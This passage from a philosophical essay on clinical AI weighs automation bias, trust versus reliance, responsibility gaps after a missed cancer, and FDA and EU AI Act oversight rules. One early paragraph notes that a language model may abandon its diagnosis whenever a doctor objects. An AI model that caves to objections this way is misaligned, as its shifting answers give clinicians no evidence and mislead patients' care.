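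Kudina and de Boer report that, in the same research, less experienced doctors often improved their diagnoses by switching to the program's suggestion, while more experienced ones checked the alternatives and kept their original diagnosis, which turned out to be correct. A doctor who switches because the program is usually right may well be choosing sensibly, but she has learned less about the blemish than the trainees did and has no way to notice if the program is faulty the next day.

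### Is an algorithm just another opaque colleague?

Doctors also rely on people whose reasons they can't follow. A surgeon acts on a pathologist's report without looking down the microscope, and the pathologist may be unable to say exactly how she recognised the tumour. As Hanhart and Zohar report, the philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that depending on other people's knowledge is a normal part of knowing things. Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi, who write about medical education, add that human expertise is about as hard to trace as an algorithm's output. They conclude that students should learn to work with opacity instead of trying to see inside the black box.

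Hanhart and Zohar agree that experts are opaque, but think algorithms differ from experts in ways that matter for diagnosis. One difference is that nobody can question an algorithm or hold it to account. A radiologist who can't say why a nodule looks malignant can still listen to an objection, look again and answer for her opinion. The dependence on experts that Hardwig describes is reasonable partly because their professions punish incompetence.

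The claim that nobody can question an algorithm holds for the mole classifier but is partly out of date for language models. A doctor can ask a language model why it suspects pneumonia, object that the patient has no fever and get a reply to her objection. The reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer, but the same may be true of a radiologist explaining a snap judgement, and in both cases the doctor can check the stated reasons against the patient. If the model abandons its diagnosis whenever she objects, however, the change gives her no evidence about who was right. Checking can also fail, as when CORA's sources persuaded dermatologists to give up correct answers.

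The claim about accountability still holds, but not every source a clinician uses has to be accountable. A textbook's author may be dead and beyond being held to account, yet a doctor who relies on the book can still make up her own mind. Accountability matters more when a source gives a verdict on a particular patient, because the doctor is then tempted to accept it without working through the case herself. Hanhart and Zohar come close to this when they note that a doctor consults a colleague when she is in doubt, whereas an algorithm supplies a result for every patient, often before she has looked. They treat this as an extra feature, but it may distinguish an algorithm from a colleague or a book more than opacity does. It also depends on how a hospital installs the program, since a language model that a doctor opens only when she is puzzled is more like the colleague.

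### Errors that many patients share

Hanhart and Zohar also argue that a radiologist's mistakes are mostly idiosyncratic, because they come from her own tiredness and blind spots, while a model's mistakes affect whole groups of patients in every hospital that uses it. They cite a sepsis program, used by hundreds of American hospitals, that missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis in an independent test. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. These figures show that a poor program can spread widely, but they are weak evidence about groups because they don't show which patients it missed. A better example is the racial bias that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in an algorithm that affected the care of millions of people.

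People who train in the same way also make many of the same mistakes. Most of the radiologists missed the gorilla, and doctors in general seem to have overlooked the skin around the blemish. In the English screening records, second readers who could not see the first reader's decision still repeated more than half of her false alarms. The difference between human and program error is one of degree, though it can be large, since another radiologist brings a somewhat different set of blind spots to a hospital than another copy of the same program would.

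A language model's answers vary more than a classifier's, because a doctor who rephrases her question may get a different answer. But two answers from the same model are less independent than two doctors' opinions. If the model's training data contained little about a disease in some group of patients, both answers are likely to be less accurate.

Systematic errors also make it easier for a clinician to keep her own judgement, because people can find and document them. If she learns that a program does badly on dark skin or blurred photographs, she can check those cases more carefully. She can't know in advance when a colleague will be tired and more likely to make mistakes.

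### Credentials that concern populations

The remaining difference is that the evidence for an algorithm's accuracy comes from a population, while a clinician owes her judgement to one patient. Programs that detect diabetic eye disease reach an AUROC of about 0.96 in ordinary use, but Hanhart and Zohar point out that this doesn't establish whether a program has classified a particular patient correctly.

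That is true of entailment, but such figures can still be good evidence about a patient. IDx-DR, a program that refers patients without a doctor's review, detected 87.2 per cent of the patients with disease in its main trial and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, someone whom the program clears has a chance of about 1.5 per cent of having it after all:

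12.8 / (12.8 + 816.3) = 1.5%.

(These are the numbers of ill and healthy patients it would clear out of 1,000.) Where 30 per cent have the disease, the chance is about 5.7 per cent. Knowing which clinic she is in therefore helps a doctor judge how likely her patient is to be ill.

Hanhart and Zohar imagine a trainee whose patient is 58, has had diabetes for 15 years and has just had a negative result from a photograph of barely acceptable quality. No trial will have studied many people exactly like him, so she has to judge how far the published figures apply to him, which nobody can do by reading off a number. But she would have to make the same judgement about any laboratory test, and about a colleague's opinion, because the colleague's good record also comes from other patients.

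A colleague can, however, take account of what is unusual about this man. IDx-DR can't, because it receives only the photograph. A language model can take in his age, his history and a warning about the photograph, so in this respect it is closer to a human colleague than to an image classifier. But only its results with many patients can show whether it gives these details the right weight.

### Trust and reliance

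Hanhart and Zohar use these differences to argue that medical schools are wrong to teach "calibrated trust" in algorithms. We rely on a bridge but trust a friend, because a friend has made commitments and can betray us. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley concludes that an algorithm can be reliable but never trustworthy. Hanhart and Zohar leave that question open and adopt a less demanding definition from Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, on which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. On that definition, teaching clinicians to trust an output means teaching them to stop checking it.

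On one view, trust belongs with the people and institutions behind a program, such as its developers, the regulator and the hospital that bought it, because they can break commitments and answer for doing so. A clinician should not trust the program's result for a particular patient but only rely on it, and only as far as she can validate it. The typical mistake is to move from trusting the institutions to relying on the result without noticing, as when a doctor accepts today's result because the regulator has cleared the program. Automation bias, on this view, begins when a clinician stops doing the checks that made her reliance reasonable.

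This describes the mistake well, but it uses "trust" in two senses. Trusting the output means checking it less, while trusting the developers means expecting them to keep their commitments. If trusting the developers also meant checking less, it would be unwise too, because a hospital ought to keep monitoring how their program performs.

Checking less is also sometimes the right policy. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 1,000 results and a doctor needs five minutes to check each result. She would spend about 83 hours looking for one error, which she might miss anyway, and would have less time for other patients. She would do better to check the results most likely to be wrong, such as the one from the poor photograph. Hanhart and Zohar could accept this as calibrated reliance, and they admit that people who recommend calibrated trust may mean the same thing. They also don't deny that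 programs help. In one trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the share of breast cancers that screening detected from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent without increasing false alarms.

Agreement between a clinician and a program warrants caution. Clinicians tend to investigate a result that contradicts their view and accept one that confirms it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such "false confirmation" leads to errors in 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the program are. A clinician usually doesn't know whether she and the program tend to make the same mistakes, and feeling more confident when they agree doesn't help her find out.

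### When the judgement is still hers

A clinician's judgement can be her own even if a tool has thoroughly shaped it. But it must depend on the patient's condition and not merely on the tool's output, so that she would notice if the output didn't match the condition. Where she can't examine the condition herself, as with a blood test, she needs to know when the instrument is likely to be wrong. Hanhart and Zohar compare this to prescribing. A doctor need not know how a factory makes a drug, but she must know what it is for, when not to use it and what harm it can do. The staff of the Estonian laboratory apparently lacked this kind of knowledge about their instrument.

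Bearman and Ajjawi could accept this condition, since it doesn't require her to see inside the program. Hanhart and Zohar think that trainees, at least, should also record their own reading before they see the program's. That is a good way to learn, but it seems too strict as a general test of whether a judgement is the doctor's own. A doctor who hears a colleague's opinion first can still assess it properly, though it may be harder.

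She should also be able to defend her judgement to a patient or a colleague without reciting the score. Andrea Westlund makes a similar condition part of autonomy itself. She argues that people can autonomously accept even norms that subordinate them, provided they are answerable to others for accepting them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would say that giving reasons is not enough. They think that deciding what should be done for a patient requires practical wisdom and a direct response to his suffering, and that no algorithm can supply either. That may be so, but a doctor who reads a score and then makes the decision herself hasn't left it to the algorithm. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also accept that refusing an accurate tool without good reason would be a professional failure.

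Finally, she needs the time and authority to disagree with the tool. Philosophers differ on whether a clinician who lacks them can still judge autonomously. If autonomy depends only on how she thinks, a radiologist with one minute per scan might still do so, although haste makes it less likely. Brison and others count real options as part of autonomy, so on their view she can't, however well she reasons. In practice, both views would require a hospital to give her more time.

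Van Voorst would presumably reply that no clinician who works with algorithms decides separately enough from them to meet these conditions. But the Dutch dermatologist who distrusted high scores seems to have met most of them, though he couldn't fully explain his doubts. He knew how the program tended to go wrong, which made him better able to disagree with it.

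## Who is responsible for a decision that neither made alone?

Suppose van Voorst is right, and the radiologist and her software decided together that the nodule was harmless. The patient still has a cancer that nobody treated in time. The hospital still has to find out what went wrong, tell him, and protect the next patient. A theory about who made the decision won't settle all of this, because a person can be responsible in some senses but not others.

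### What the review could be asking

The reviewers might want to know what caused the delay. The radiologist's signature, the software's score and the hospital's rule that scores under 5 need no follow-up all helped cause it. But being one of the causes is not always a reason for criticism. The secretary who booked the scan also contributed to the mistaken report, and nobody would think worse of her for it.

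Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a decision, which Andreas Matthias (2004) states in a fairly standard form in *The responsibility gap*. The person must have been able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives (the control condition), and she must have known the relevant facts about what she was doing (the knowledge condition). Taken literally, the knowledge condition excuses too much, since it would excuse a radiologist who didn't know the relevant facts because she signed the report without opening the scan. Ignorance should excuse her only if nobody could reasonably have expected her to know better.

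A person can also owe an explanation without being to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls the duty to give others one's reasons "moral accountability". The patient may ask the radiologist why she thought the nodule was harmless, and she should tell him even if any good radiologist would have thought the same. Finally, somebody has a duty to prevent similar errors. A head of radiology who took the job last week has this duty even though she did nothing to cause the original error.

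Whether the radiologist meets the two conditions for blame depends on the details of the case. In most versions she had control, because her hospital neither required nor forbade a follow-up scan. What she should have known depends on the nodule. If it was small, smooth and no bigger than on an earlier scan, most competent radiologists would have cleared it, and she is not to blame. If it had the ragged edges that often indicate cancer, and she glanced at the score of 3 and signed, she probably is to blame. In both versions the score, the signature and the harm are the same, and the software may have influenced her.

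It is also possible that nobody misjudged anything. If the software's scores are accurate, about 30 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 3 have cancer, and this patient may be one of them. A hospital that requires no follow-up below 5 has accepted that it will miss some of these cancers, knowing roughly how many but not in which patients. In that case, the choice of threshold is the decision that needs defending.

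### "She chose to rely on it"

Nearly all the Dutch cardiologists Drogt and colleagues interviewed thought the clinician should remain fully responsible. One argument for this view is that she chose to rely on the tool. Matthias describes a similar traditional rule for machines, under which someone who operates a machine as its maker specified accepts responsibility for what it does, while the maker is responsible for defects. If a man burns his house down with an ordinary candle, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. On this view, the radiologist took responsibility for the score when she signed the report. After the error, she would owe the patient an explanation and an apology, and she would have to change how she reads scans.

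But she probably did not choose the software. Her hospital runs it on every chest scan, and she can't forget a number once she has seen it. A defender of the argument can reply that she still chose how to use the number, because she could have studied the nodule properly before accepting it. This is true, but it makes her responsible for her own reading and not for the program's. Relying on a tool with a good record is also not always a fault. A doctor who acts on a laboratory result that turns out to be wrong has usually done nothing wrong.

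The argument from choice is stronger when it concerns the decision to use the system at all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who knows that a system is unpredictable, uses it on a mission anyway, and can be culpable for the civilians it kills. In the radiologist's case, the commander's counterpart is whoever decided to install the software and set the threshold. If choosing to rely on a tool makes a person responsible, that reasoning applies to the hospital's managers at least as well as it does to her.

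*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why people tend to blame the person nearest the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of a technical system she had little control over.

Elish's main historical example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full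 throughout the accident. Managers had also tolerated clogged filters for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing the valves.

If reviewers of the scan looked only at the radiologist's signature, they would make the same mistake. Under Elish's approach, before deciding whether to discipline the radiologist, they would have to ask who designed a display that showed only a 3, who set the threshold, and how many scans she had to read that day.

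One could object that operators sometimes deserve the blame. The operators at Three Mile Island did turn off the pumps, and a radiologist may really have been careless. Elish concedes that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she argues that an account which stops there is incomplete. Her concept does not imply that the nearest human is always innocent. That is a fair reply, but it means we can't tell from the concept alone when blame is misplaced. We also need the conditions of control and knowledge. A radiologist who has ten minutes for the scan and a warning about the program's weaknesses, and makes use of neither, is not a crumple zone, whereas one who has a minute and no warning very likely is.

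### Is there a gap?

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides philosophers into those who doubt that technology creates such gaps, those who think it does but are not very concerned, and those who are concerned.

Matthias is concerned that we cannot justly blame anyone for a growing class of machine actions. He argues that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control or predict. A machine that learns changes the rules by which it acts, so its makers gradually lose the ability to predict what it will do, and its operators can predict it no better. He thinks society will not give up such machines, because they do work that simpler programs cannot.

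One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to be very unlikely to miss a cancer, which made false alarms more common. If the program tells a healthy man that he has cancer, Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame, because he did the best he could by making the less dangerous kind of error the more likely one. Matthias also considers having a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he dismisses this as a "trivial solution" because the program was meant for places that have no such expert.

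The radiologist's hospital does have one, so its error doesn't fit his description very well. Her software also probably has fixed parameters, so it wouldn't have kept learning in ways its maker couldn't control after the hospital installed it. The programs that screen for diabetic eye disease without review are closer to what he had in mind. Similarly, Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, argues against replacing clinicians with AI, partly because a responsibility gap would be likely, and favours programs that only assist. But a hospital could also create a gap with an assisting program by making its radiologists work too fast to check it, although we could then blame the hospital for doing so.

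Matthias says that knowing how a machine performs on average does not help to meet the knowledge condition, because a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. A more general objection to this is that we blame people for taking risks even when they could not have known whom they would harm. A woman who drives with worn brakes doesn't know which pedestrian she will hit. Similarly, if a manufacturer knew that its program missed one cancer in ten and advertised it as nearly perfect, it would be to blame for the missed cancers, even if it could not have predicted any one of them.

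Matthias could answer that if the manufacturer disclosed the rate and the hospital reasonably accepted it, nobody is to blame for the missed cancer. But this is not obviously a gap, because not every harm is somebody's fault. He accepts this in his example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm. In such cases, he says, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, for example through insurance. If the patient's delayed diagnosis was an accident of this kind, a common fund would pay for his treatment and any compensation, and nobody would have to apologise for wrongdoing.

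Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who wrote about military robots, think that accidents with AI can be acceptable in this way. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report their view, bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and we accept this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this restates the problem, because people still disagree about what precautions are reasonable for AI. They also worry that Simpson and Müller would leave the standard to technical experts, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. For example, an engineer can calculate how many cancers a threshold of 2, rather than 5, would catch, but engineers alone should not decide whether that is worth the extra radiation and worry for healthy patients.

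Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps, which need not occur together. One is in culpability. Another is in moral accountability, and their example is a doctor who can't explain her diagnosis to a patient because she doesn't understand the program behind it. A gap in public accountability opens when a public body depends on software whose workings citizens can't scrutinise. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, opens when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't or won't fulfil it.

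This is a clear improvement on asking whether "the" gap exists. If the radiologist tells her patient that the nodule was 4 millimetres wide, smooth and unchanged in two years, she has accounted for her judgement, even if she doesn't know why the program gave it a 3. If all she can say is that the program gave it a 3, there is a gap in accountability, whether or not anyone is to blame. A more transparent program might help her, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say explainable AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing the gaps. An explanation may come too late to prevent anything, and a person who knows a system's limits can answer for using it without knowing how it works internally. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, also argues that doctors can use a program accountably without explanations from it.

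To prevent gaps in responsibility, they propose a "tracing condition", which requires that for every relevant action of a system, at least one person should understand what the system can and can't do and recognise that others may rightly hold her to account for that action. In the radiologist's hospital, the review would look for such a person. If it found none, the hospital and the manufacturer would have to give somebody the knowledge, time and authority to fill the role before the hospital used the software again.

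The condition is meant to prevent scapegoating as well as impunity, since it isn't enough to name someone who lacks a fair chance to avoid the error. That is the reply to a sceptic who says that this only appoints a scapegoat in advance. A harder problem is that the knowledge may be divided. The engineers may know that the program underrates nodules next to blood vessels, while only the radiologist can see that this nodule is next to one. Neither knew enough to prevent the error, but somebody could have told the radiologist about the weakness. The gap is then the result of an omission, and one can ask whose job it was to tell her.

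Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology opens a gap in responsibility. He argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process, which can take in new technological entities. In the case of the scan, the hospital might treat the program somewhat like an unreliable colleague. It would stop using the program, have the manufacturer correct it, and resume using it once its results had improved. It would also ask the people involved to explain what they did.

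It seems odd to call this holding the program responsible. A garage that replaces a worn tyre does not hold the tyre responsible, and a program sent back to its maker understands the complaint no better than the tyre does. Someone who shares Tigard's view could rightly answer that people also correct one another to prevent future harm, and that this doesn't require the wrongdoer to feel guilty. But the duty to prevent a repeat never seemed to be missing, since the hospital can withdraw a program whether or not the program is responsible. Matthias thought we would lose somebody to blame, and a flexible practice of blaming lets people pick a target without showing that the target deserves it.

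John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) and argues that some gaps are welcome, because a machine could relieve people of the heavy burden of choosing when every option wrongs somebody. This has some appeal if a doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients who will die without it, but much less for the missed nodule. Clearing it was not a tragic choice, and hearing that the computer had relieved staff of the decision would not help the patient.

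### Responsibility without fault

Sometimes each person's mistake is too small to deserve much blame. For example, the engineers might train the program mostly on scans from an older machine, the hospital's buyer might not test it on the new machine, the head of department might cut the time for each scan by a minute, and the radiologist might look a little less carefully than usual. Any one of these alone would probably do no harm. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies had it long before AI.

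In "Faultless Responsibility" (2016), Luciano Floridi proposed that when many small actions together cause a harm, every agent in the causal network should be held fully responsible by default, whatever each intended, unless good reasons override this. He took the idea partly from strict liability, the legal rule that makes someone liable for a harm without proof of fault, and partly from back propagation, the method of training neural networks by passing the error in the output back through the connections that produced it. If all the agents know in advance that they will have to answer for the result, they have a reason to watch the whole network and not only their own part. After the missed cancer, the engineers, the buyer, the head of department and the radiologist would all have to answer for it and change something, even if they could prove that their own mistakes were trivial.

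Many people will find it unfair to hold someone responsible who did nothing wrong. Floridi's defenders can say that the purpose is to improve the network, not to condemn its members, so this kind of fairness matters less than it would for punishment. That answer is reasonable as long as the hospital keeps improvement separate from punishment. If the hospital puts the radiologist's "faultless" responsibility on her record and denies her a promotion because of it, it is blaming her without the usual safeguards.

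The comparison with back propagation also exposes a weakness in Floridi's default, which gives everybody the same full responsibility. Back propagation works because it changes each connection according to how much that connection affected the error. The secretary who booked the scan is in the causal network too, but making her answer for the missed cancer would improve nothing. She would have to be an exception, and the obvious reason is that she could not have prevented the error by doing her job better. So even responsibility without fault has to depend on what each person was able to do. A hospital can't avoid judging this by dividing responsibility in proportion to causal contribution, because the available measure of the human share counts random overrides as a contribution.

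In "Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI" (2023), Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby accept that opaque programs create responsibility gaps. They propose that the people and organisations concerned voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms for which, strictly speaking, they are not to blame. Bernard Williams described a comparable case from ordinary life, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no more than a bystander did. A radiologist who missed a cancer that anyone would have missed might likewise visit the patient, say she is sorry and help arrange his treatment. The manufacturer might investigate the case without waiting for a lawsuit, and the hospital might recheck other patients with low scores.

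This arrangement suits the patient's needs better than a search for a culprit. But a conscientious doctor who has to face her patient will probably come forward before a company whose lawyers have advised it to say nothing. If so, the clinician would become a moral crumple zone with her own consent. Lang and his co-authors could answer that the duties are supposed to be shared, and that a clinician who volunteers alone has not done what they recommend. A hospital could make sharing more likely by asking the manufacturer for these commitments when buying the program. A manufacturer that promises in the contract to investigate every serious miss takes on that duty voluntarily but can't withdraw after an error.

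### Does joint agency excuse anyone?

The proposals so far assume that we can pick out the people involved and ask what each of them did. The sociologist Cordula Kropp and the child psychiatrist Tobias Renner question this in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026). Like Callon and Law, they think that the ability to act arises from relations between people and things, and they call this ability "co-agency". They argue that responsibility arises in the relations between actors, human or digital, and can't belong to any of them separately.

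Kropp and Renner's example is Noah, a composite case of a boy who learned to wash his hands during the COVID-19 pandemic and developed a compulsion. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate and alerts him when he is under stress, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over. Kropp and Renner point out that the boy's behaviour has become automatic, and that the device is supposed to help him make conscious decisions again. They conclude that we can't simply attribute purposeful action to people and automatic action to machines.

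That is a good observation about Noah, and perhaps about a radiologist who has begun to click "accept" without thinking, but it doesn't show that the wristband shares responsibility with him. Most of what Kropp and Renner go on to say about responsibility concerns people. They write that humans can deliberately change technology while technology can't change itself, and that the "decisive moment" is an organisation's decision to bring AI into its existing structure of responsibilities. They also want therapists to remain able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data. These points are sensible, and each identifies particular people or organisations that have something to do.

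Kropp and Renner offer seven guidelines instead of a rule for allocating responsibility, and say they have no definitive answer on how to organise it. In the case of the missed cancer, a hospital following the guidelines would keep its threshold open to revision, validate the program continuously, especially after a change such as a new scanner, and make sure that radiologists can still work without it. One objection is that the guidelines don't assign these tasks to anyone in particular. Kropp and Renner themselves warn that in such networks therapists, technicians and families may each assume that somebody else will take responsibility. They might reply that the guidelines are for the whole alliance of people who shape the network, but one of those people must still be given the job of checking the threshold.

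Neither their view nor van Voorst's by itself excuses the radiologist. Somebody might argue that she is not to blame because the hybrid of doctor and program made the decision, but this wrongly assumes that only the one who made a decision can be to blame for it. If two burglars carry out a safe that neither could have lifted alone, they stole it jointly, and each is to blame for his part. The radiologist's part was to look at the nodule and sign the report, and we can ask whether she did that with reasonable care, whoever or whatever made the decision.

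The blame also could not pass from the radiologist to the hybrid, which is not a group agent in its own right. An agent can be to blame only if it can understand a complaint and respond to it. The hybrid can do this only because she can, so blaming it while excusing her would amount to blaming nobody.

The excuse would also apply to everyone else involved. If no one decides separately from the things around her, this is true of the engineer who trained the program and the manager who bought it, as it is of Andrew, the laboratory director Callon and Law describe. They too depend on colleagues, spreadsheets and software, so the theory can't excuse the radiologist and still blame the manager. It must excuse everyone or no one. If it excuses everyone, it also excuses a surgeon who operates drunk, because he needed a scalpel and a nurse, and few of its supporters would accept that.

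Influence can excuse someone, but in a more ordinary way. If a laboratory mislabels a blood sample and a doctor treats the wrong patient, she has an excuse because she had a false belief and no reason to doubt it. The score of 3 may have misled the radiologist similarly. If the hospital gave her one minute per scan, she has a different excuse, which is that she had limited control over how she read it. Both excuses depend on comparing what she did with what a competent radiologist could have done with better information or more time. That comparison makes sense only if we can consider her abilities apart from the program's output, at least well enough to say what was reasonable to expect of her. Denying that there is a separate decision-maker therefore removes the best arguments in a clinician's defence and leaves her only an excuse that everyone else has too.

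### Can designers, buyers and hospitals escape?

Sharing blame among several parties doesn't reduce each one's share of it. When two men push a third off a bridge, each is as guilty as he would have been alone. In the same way, the radiologist's carelessness doesn't make it any less wrong for a manufacturer to hide a known defect. The duty to prevent a repeat isn't a fixed amount to be divided either, because the manufacturer and the hospital can each have a complete list of things to do. Spreading responsibility seems to excuse organisations because people picture it as a fixed amount, so that if ten parties share it, each appears to have a tenth. Compensation money does work like this, and how the law divides it is a separate matter.

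The more serious danger is that each party will point to the next. The manufacturer can say that a clinician was supposed to review the score, the clinician that the hospital's rule required no follow-up, and the hospital that the regulator had cleared the product. Vague talk of a network makes this easier, since it names nobody. The remedy is to describe the network in more detail, decision by decision. For the missed cancer, the result might look like this:

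| Decision | Who made it | They are to blame if | After the error they must |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to train and test the program | The manufacturer | They knew, or should have found out, that it underrates such nodules, and gave no warning | Look for the cause and warn other hospitals |
| To buy it | The hospital | They never asked about its weaknesses or tried it on their own scans | Test it on past patients whose diagnosis is now certain |
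| To require no follow-up under 5 | The hospital | They had good evidence that a lower threshold was worth its costs, and ignored it | Reconsider the threshold and recheck patients with similar nodules |
| How long to allow for each scan | The head of department | They knew that nobody could examine a nodule in that time | Allow more time or reduce the workload |
| To call this nodule harmless | The radiologist | The signs of cancer were visible and she had time to see them | Explain her reading to the patient and learn from the case |

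Several rows could be true at once, or none. If none is true, nobody is to blame for the missed cancer. The last column still applies, because it depends on who can do something useful, not on who did something wrong. The table also has no row for the hybrid of radiologist and program, and it is hard to think what would go in one.

Reviews tend to stop at the last person involved in a decision. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think she was not the only one in control. Uber had chosen to test features on a public road before they were safe, and the state authorities had allowed it because they hoped to attract technology companies. In their view, Uber and the state authorities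 therefore both bear some moral culpability, at least on the face of it, and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation, even if the driver was also at fault.

An organisation can also try to avoid responsibility by pleading ignorance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that companies often keep their programs' workings secret to protect themselves from competitors, and that private contractors have been unable or unwilling to explain mistakes made by the software that some American states use to allocate welfare benefits. A hospital that buys such a program may truthfully tell a patient that it doesn't know why his score was so low. But the hospital knowingly accepted the secrecy when it signed the contract, so its ignorance doesn't excuse it in the way that the radiologist's does if nobody told her what the program tends to miss.

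## What do law and professional rules assume about the clinician?

The patient with the missed cancer could sue the radiologist, her hospital or the manufacturer, or complain to the radiologist's licensing authority. The rules mostly assume that the radiologist is independent, but they define independence differently. American device law focuses on whether she can check the software's reasons, while the European AI Act puts more weight on whether she can overrule it. A malpractice court compares her with other doctors.

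### The American test

In the United States, software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse images or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result. It must support the professional with recommendations, which the FDA takes to mean that it must not replace or direct her judgement. It must also let her review the basis for those recommendations. Software that meets these conditions can be used without the agency's review, so the clinician, rather than the regulator, is expected to notice when it is wrong.

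The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version that was three weeks old. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the earlier version without asking for public comment, and calls this unusual for changes of that size. The commissioner said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Manufacturers need not follow the guidance if they satisfy the statute another way.

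To let a clinician review the basis for a recommendation, the FDA advises the manufacturer to explain in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how the program performed in clinical studies. The program should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. Much of this information is about the program in general. A doctor may learn from it that her patient is unlike the people in the studies, but not why the program gave him a particular score. The FDA suggests explaining the individual result by showing how the program applied its logic to the patient's data, for instance by matching the data to the criteria in a guideline. This is easy for a program that follows published guidelines, but a program that has learned its own patterns from thousands of records may have no such criteria to show.

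The FDA also regulates software for urgent decisions, in which it expects automation bias to increase. It would not regulate a program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours. Covington points out that the agency still hasn't said what makes a decision time-critical. The FDA's examples depend on what the manufacturer intends, so a program that predicts long-term risk would stay unregulated even if a hospital gave its doctors one minute to consider the result.

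In principle, software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails too, because the FDA regards it as directing the clinician. But the agency says it won't enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. Software may therefore turn a radiologist's own findings into a report with a single diagnosis, as long as she reviews and finalises it. This is reasonable where there is only one sensible option, but the program's output determines whether the clinician sees any others.

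In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, rather than guidance, on generative programs. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA proposes to evaluate these programs somewhat as medical educators evaluate doctors, first on clinical knowledge and safe behaviour and then in realistic conditions. It also reports that the FDA paper treats a program that acts under a clinician's continuous supervision as less risky than one that acts alone. That is right only if the clinician catches a fair number of the program's errors, so manufacturers ought to test the two together.

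A new Californian law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). This could mean only that nobody may punish doctors for overruling a program. It could also mean that doctors must have enough time to form their own view, which would be a much more demanding and more useful rule.

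### The power to overrule

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

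These articles protect independence of agency and, to a lesser extent, evidential independence. They do not require the clinician to form her own view before seeing the system's output, or require anyone to measure how often she catches its errors. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the physicians in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice than with sound advice even after 20 hours of training in using AI critically.

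The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before users act on it. Breast screening programmes use two readers for a similar reason, but the Act does not extend this rule to medicine. Even two separate verifiers would start from a match the computer had proposed, so their errors would probably not be statistically independent of the computer's or each other's.

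Neither article applies to diagnostic software yet. The radiologist's program will normally count as high-risk, because European device law requires an outside body to assess it. But according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Cobalt gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in medical devices, and says the duties were postponed because technical standards and official guidelines were not ready. Systems for emergency patient triage are on a separate list, for which the duties begin on 2 December 2027. Hospitals must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

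### When the score is the decision

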